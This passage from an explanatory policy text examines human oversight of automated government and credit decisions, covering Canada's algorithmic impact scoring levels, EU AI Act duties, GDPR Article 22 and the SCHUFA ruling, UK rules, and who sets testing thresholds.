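| No automation | Serious, where nobody can test the outputs or correct the errors | Slow, and people make mistakes too |

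The case for requiring a person's approval is stronger when the consequences are severe and irreversible, provided that the person is accurate enough to justify the review under the cost rule. High volume weakens the case. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a week and a proper review takes six minutes, the reviews take 1,000 hours a week, which requires about 27 full-time officers. With ten officers, each file gets a little over two minutes, and their approval may provide very little oversight.

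Monitoring works only if errors show up soon enough. The number of people a fault reaches is roughly the cases per week, times the share affected, times the weeks until someone stops the system. At Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week, a fault affecting one notice in ten that took five weeks to find would reach 10,000 people. The agency could reduce this number by starting with a few hundred cases, or by holding each letter for two weeks so that staff can withdraw it.

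A bank's fraud system blocks card payments too quickly for a person to approve each decision, but staff can set limits in advance and unblock a card when the customer calls. With loans and cancer screening, errors may take years to show, so monitoring outcomes comes too late for many of the people affected. Organisations then have to rely more on testing before launch and on audits in which an expert establishes the right answer.

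Review by exception often treats favourable and unfavourable outcomes differently. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025), from Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), describes a system that processes applications for social insurance numbers. The system never rejects an application itself, and an agent reviews any potential rejection. This protects applicants from automated refusals but does not by itself guard against mistaken approvals.

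A random sample is more likely to include a common fault than a rare one. If a fault affects 2 per cent of decisions, a sample of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one affected file. If it affects one decision in 1,000, the chance is 18 per cent. Finding the fault doesn't help affected people outside the sample until the agency reopens their cases.

It makes sense to leave a decision to people when no one can establish what a right output would be, or when errors are irreversible and reviewers can't catch them. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, including predicting solely from a person's profile that they will commit a crime. In other cases, an agency should compare the system with the officials who would otherwise decide, since the officials' errors may be just as hard to reverse.

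### Approval for critical steps only

Choosing the level of oversight is harder with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by using other software. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends reserving human approval for critical or irreversible steps, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, and limiting what an agent can access.

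Suppose an agent handles 500 benefit cases a day and takes 40 steps in each. Approving every step would mean 20,000 approvals a day. If the agency requires approval only to stop a payment or demand money back, and one case in ten involves such a step, officers have 50 approvals a day and can spend several minutes on each.

However, an early mistake can make a later step look reasonable. If the agent opens the wrong person's employment record, the officer who approves the final step may see a tidy summary of the wrong facts. She needs access to the original documents, and the agency should check a sample of the steps that nobody approved. The agency also has to set the list of critical steps in the software around the agent, because if the agent decides which steps are critical, a mistake can let a critical step go ahead without approval.

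### Canada's four levels

Canada has gone further than most governments in scoring risk numerically. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019 and covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the rules by having someone sign off on the system's output.

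The department first completes a questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes in its May 2026 version. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points: 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm, 8 for the type of decision, 52 for its impact and 55 for the data. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask how the department will manage those risks. The score is then

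current score = raw risk score, if the mitigation score is below 80 per cent of its maximum

current score = 0.85 × raw risk score, if it is 80 per cent or more.

The current score divided by 169 determines the level. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, publishes the final result, and updates it when the system's functions or scope change.

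Amendments on 24 June 2025 gave the directive its current form. They strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The requirements in the table come from the draft of those amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Section numbers changed between the draft and the final directive, so some details may have too.

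| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects | Minor, brief, easily reversed | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | High, difficult to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Final decision | System may decide; staff can override it | System may decide; staff can override it | A person | A person |
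| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal |
| Training | Using and explaining the system | Using and explaining the system | Also technical, and recurring | Also technical, and recurring |
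| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The draft requires notice to clients at every risk level. It also directs departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides, and to use those records to correct problems. Giving individual reasons might have helped Robodebt's recipients, because a letter explaining the main factors behind the debt would have had to mention income averaging.

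### A benefits system at Level I

Employment Insurance pays benefits to Canadians who have lost their jobs. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, staff recalculate a claim when new information suggests the benefit was wrong, and an underpaid claimant receives the difference. The department built a machine-learning system to reduce this workload.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the system, which predate the 2025 amendments, give a raw risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score is also 30, so the department received no deduction, and the system is at Level I. On today's scale, 30 out of 169 points would be 18 per cent, which is still Level I, but the questions have changed and a new assessment might produce a different score.

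At the time, Level I required no expert review and no notice to claimants. One safeguard was that officers would recalculate a file if the claimant asked about it, but that helps only people who suspect a mistake. Someone the government has underpaid may never learn that she has a reason to ask if the system gives her file a low priority. The notice that the 2024 draft adds at Level I would make claimants a little more likely to ask, but reviewing a random sample of low-priority files would be a better check.

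The raw score means little without the version of the questionnaire that produced it. A related system picks out the recalculations most likely to change a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that system show a lower raw score (27) but a higher level (II). A likely explanation is that the two assessments used versions with different maximum scores.

Adding up points also has a weakness similar to that of overall grades. Full marks for the type of decision and its impact come to 60 points, or 36 per cent of the maximum, which is only Level II. A system could therefore do severe and irreversible harm without needing a person to make the final decision, if it scored low enough elsewhere. In practice, most such systems use personal data and would score more points for that, but requiring at least Level III for any irreversible decision would be safer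 than relying on the total.

The deduction can change a system's level. A system with a raw score of 95 is at 56 per cent, or Level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48 per cent. That puts the system at Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction rewards good preparation, but it removes that safeguard because the department has promised other ones.

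More worryingly, the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. On questions about risk, an unknown answer is therefore scored as low risk. The opposite default would make more sense in a sensitive setting, since a department that can't say whether its data are accurate needs more oversight. Departments also assess themselves, although publishing the answers at least lets outsiders challenge them.

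### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses into categories instead of adding up points. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, most systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and systems for certain policing purposes. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A public body can be both. Yorke notes that a body may be a provider if it builds a classifier on a bought-in model and puts it into service under its own name.

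Five articles contain most of the duties that concern testing and oversight.

- Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chose beforehand and that fit the purpose.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer how accurate the system is, what could reduce its accuracy and how to interpret its output.
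- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, along with robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. It must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

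Suppose a company sells a system that checks eligibility for housing benefit. Before testing, it might decide that the system may wrongly reject no more than 3 per cent of eligible applicants. If the test finds 2.4 per cent, the company declares that figure and the method used to measure it. A city that buys the system then trains its officers, gives them the power to overrule the system and monitors the results. The Act does not specify whether 3 per cent is acceptable. The city also needs its own test, because the declared figure may be wrong for its applicants, as the sepsis model's published accuracy was for many hospitals.

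Most providers of the listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Independent bodies assess some others, and certain police uses of biometric identification need separate authorisation. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. The Detroit arrest suggests that a second check will add little if both people only compare the same two faces.

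McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the human overseer is or how to enforce the duty. Article 26 describes what the overseer needs, and authorities will be able to fine organisations that break it. But it doesn't set a maximum caseload or the share of errors an overseer must catch. If a city appointed trained officers with full authority but gave each of them 300 files a day, it would be unclear whether they had the support the article requires.

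These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and benefits. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission must also publish guidance for those products on complying with as little burden as possible, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

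The Commission proposed the delay partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers, so these standards would give words like "appropriate" a more definite meaning. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. They released a draft on quality management for public comment in October 2025, but no harmonised standard for high-risk systems was ready at the end of that year. The finished standards will probably specify testing methods more often than pass marks, because acceptable error rates differ so much between uses.

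### When is a score already a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

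In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm every output. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

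The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's decision had counted, there would have been a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which had calculated it, would not have had to.

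The judgment considers what settles the outcome in practice, but leaves open how strongly a decision must depend on the score. Suppose a lender refuses 98 per cent of applicants with a low score. Staff may be following the score blindly, or they may be examining each file and usually finding good reasons to agree. A court or regulator would learn more from how long staff spend on a file, what else they look at and what happened in the other 2 per cent of cases.

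Regulators have tried to define real human intervention more precisely. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises July 2025 guidance under which the assessor must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This fits the experimental evidence that people add most when they know something the system does not.

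Many systems still fall outside the definition. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) examines public decisions on migration and asylum and argues that the legal categories fail to capture systems that assist officials without replacing them. For example, a program that assesses one document in an asylum claim may affect the outcome without settling it, so Article 22 may not apply. Canada's directive avoids this problem because it also covers systems that assist officials.

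In Britain, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions in the UK version of Article 22. An organisation can now use ordinary personal data to make significant automated decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter restriction still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

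If a lender in Germany automatically refuses everyone with a credit score below a certain level, both the lender and the scoring agency may have to show that one of Article 22's three exceptions applies. A lender in Britain can usually refuse applicants this way if it offers the safeguards, and the SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts. British applicants therefore depend more on challenging a decision afterwards, which helps only those who notice a mistake and have the time and confidence to object.

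The British rules still depend on how much a person contributes. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office published on 31 March 2026 treats a decision as automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The Act also requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the decision. Having a clerk confirm every score would probably not be enough in either country.

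### Who sets the pass mark?

Yorke analysed what governments ask organisations to test, using 19 documents from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, ranging from the AI Act to staff guidelines. Both the UK bodies and the EU institutions expect testing before use, monitoring, new tests after a change and human review where the stakes are high. They mostly let providers and the public bodies that use the systems choose the metrics and thresholds.

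British guidance includes some useful checks. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and a public-sector testing framework recommends trying similar prompts and testing whether staff can spot false outputs. Neither sets a common measure of agreement or specifies what to do whenever answers differ. The testing framework does give an example threshold, which is that reviewers should find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable.

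A single number like the one in that example is of limited use, because four acceptable outputs in five might be fine for first drafts of a newsletter but would be terrible for decisions about housing benefit. The result also depends on the sample. If reviewers accept 41 of 50 outputs, the system passes with 82 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 69 to 90 per cent.

There is a good case for letting organisations choose for themselves. A hospital knows better than a legislator how much harm a missed case of sepsis does and how many alerts its nurses can handle. American hospitals needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases, so a single national threshold would have been wrong for almost all of them. Yorke cites Coglianese and Crum, who argue that when one technology has so many uses and risks, regulators should require developers and users to manage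 the risks themselves, under continuing scrutiny.

A body that has already paid for a system has an interest in setting a threshold the system can pass. It can leave out disputed cases or choose a measure that makes the system look better, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. Smaller bodies may not know how to choose a threshold. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Canadian directive, told a parliamentary committee that people trying to apply it had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but nobody had developed one (testimony on openparliament.ca).

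Most arguments for discretion are about what the thresholds should be, while many of the objections are about how organisations set them. The law could therefore let each body choose its own threshold but require it to do so before testing, give reasons, count every case, test on local data and publish the result. The AI Act already requires predefined thresholds for high-risk systems. A regulator could also publish the error rates that comparable bodies achieve, to give small councils a target.

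Yorke notes that the British template for transparency records lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf tools, so an outsider may be unable to tell which version was tested. The British documents seldom specify what must happen when a system fails a check, and pausing a tool appears in guidance but not in binding rules. The EU requires deployers to suspend a system under certain conditions, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

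Yorke's analysis covers what documents require, not what organisations do. It leaves out the national guidance of EU member states, and a single researcher checked the AI-assisted coding. It therefore can't show that British bodies test less carefully than European ones. It does identify a gap in the rules for systems that only produce evidence. A ministry that uses a language model to sort letters from the public may not be deciding anyone's case, so the rules on individual decisions often won't apply, even if the results influence where the ministry spends money.

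### Responsibility for the whole system

Some financial regulators doubt that they should ask for a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

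One argument for holding a senior manager accountable for an automated system is that the people who approve single cases can rarely fix its faults. A loan officer who sees 80 applications a day may suspect that the system undervalues casual earnings, but she cannot retrain it, change its threshold or hire more staff. A senior manager can do all three. If the bank makes that manager answer for the error rate, differences between groups and audit results, the manager has a reason to look for faults that don't show up in any single file.

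Accountability for the whole system does not protect a particular applicant, however. A manager who keeps wrongful refusals below 3 per cent may have done her job well, but the people wrongly refused still need someone who can reopen their files. Responsibility can also become vague. British transparency records name an accountable role instead of a person, which makes sense when staff change jobs, but whoever holds the role needs the power to stop the system and has to be told about its problems. Robodebt's senior officials had that power, and they received legal warnings before it began and tribunal decisions while it ran. An agency could make such warnings harder to ignore by setting an error rate above which the system stops automatically and requiring the manager to publish her reasons before restarting it.
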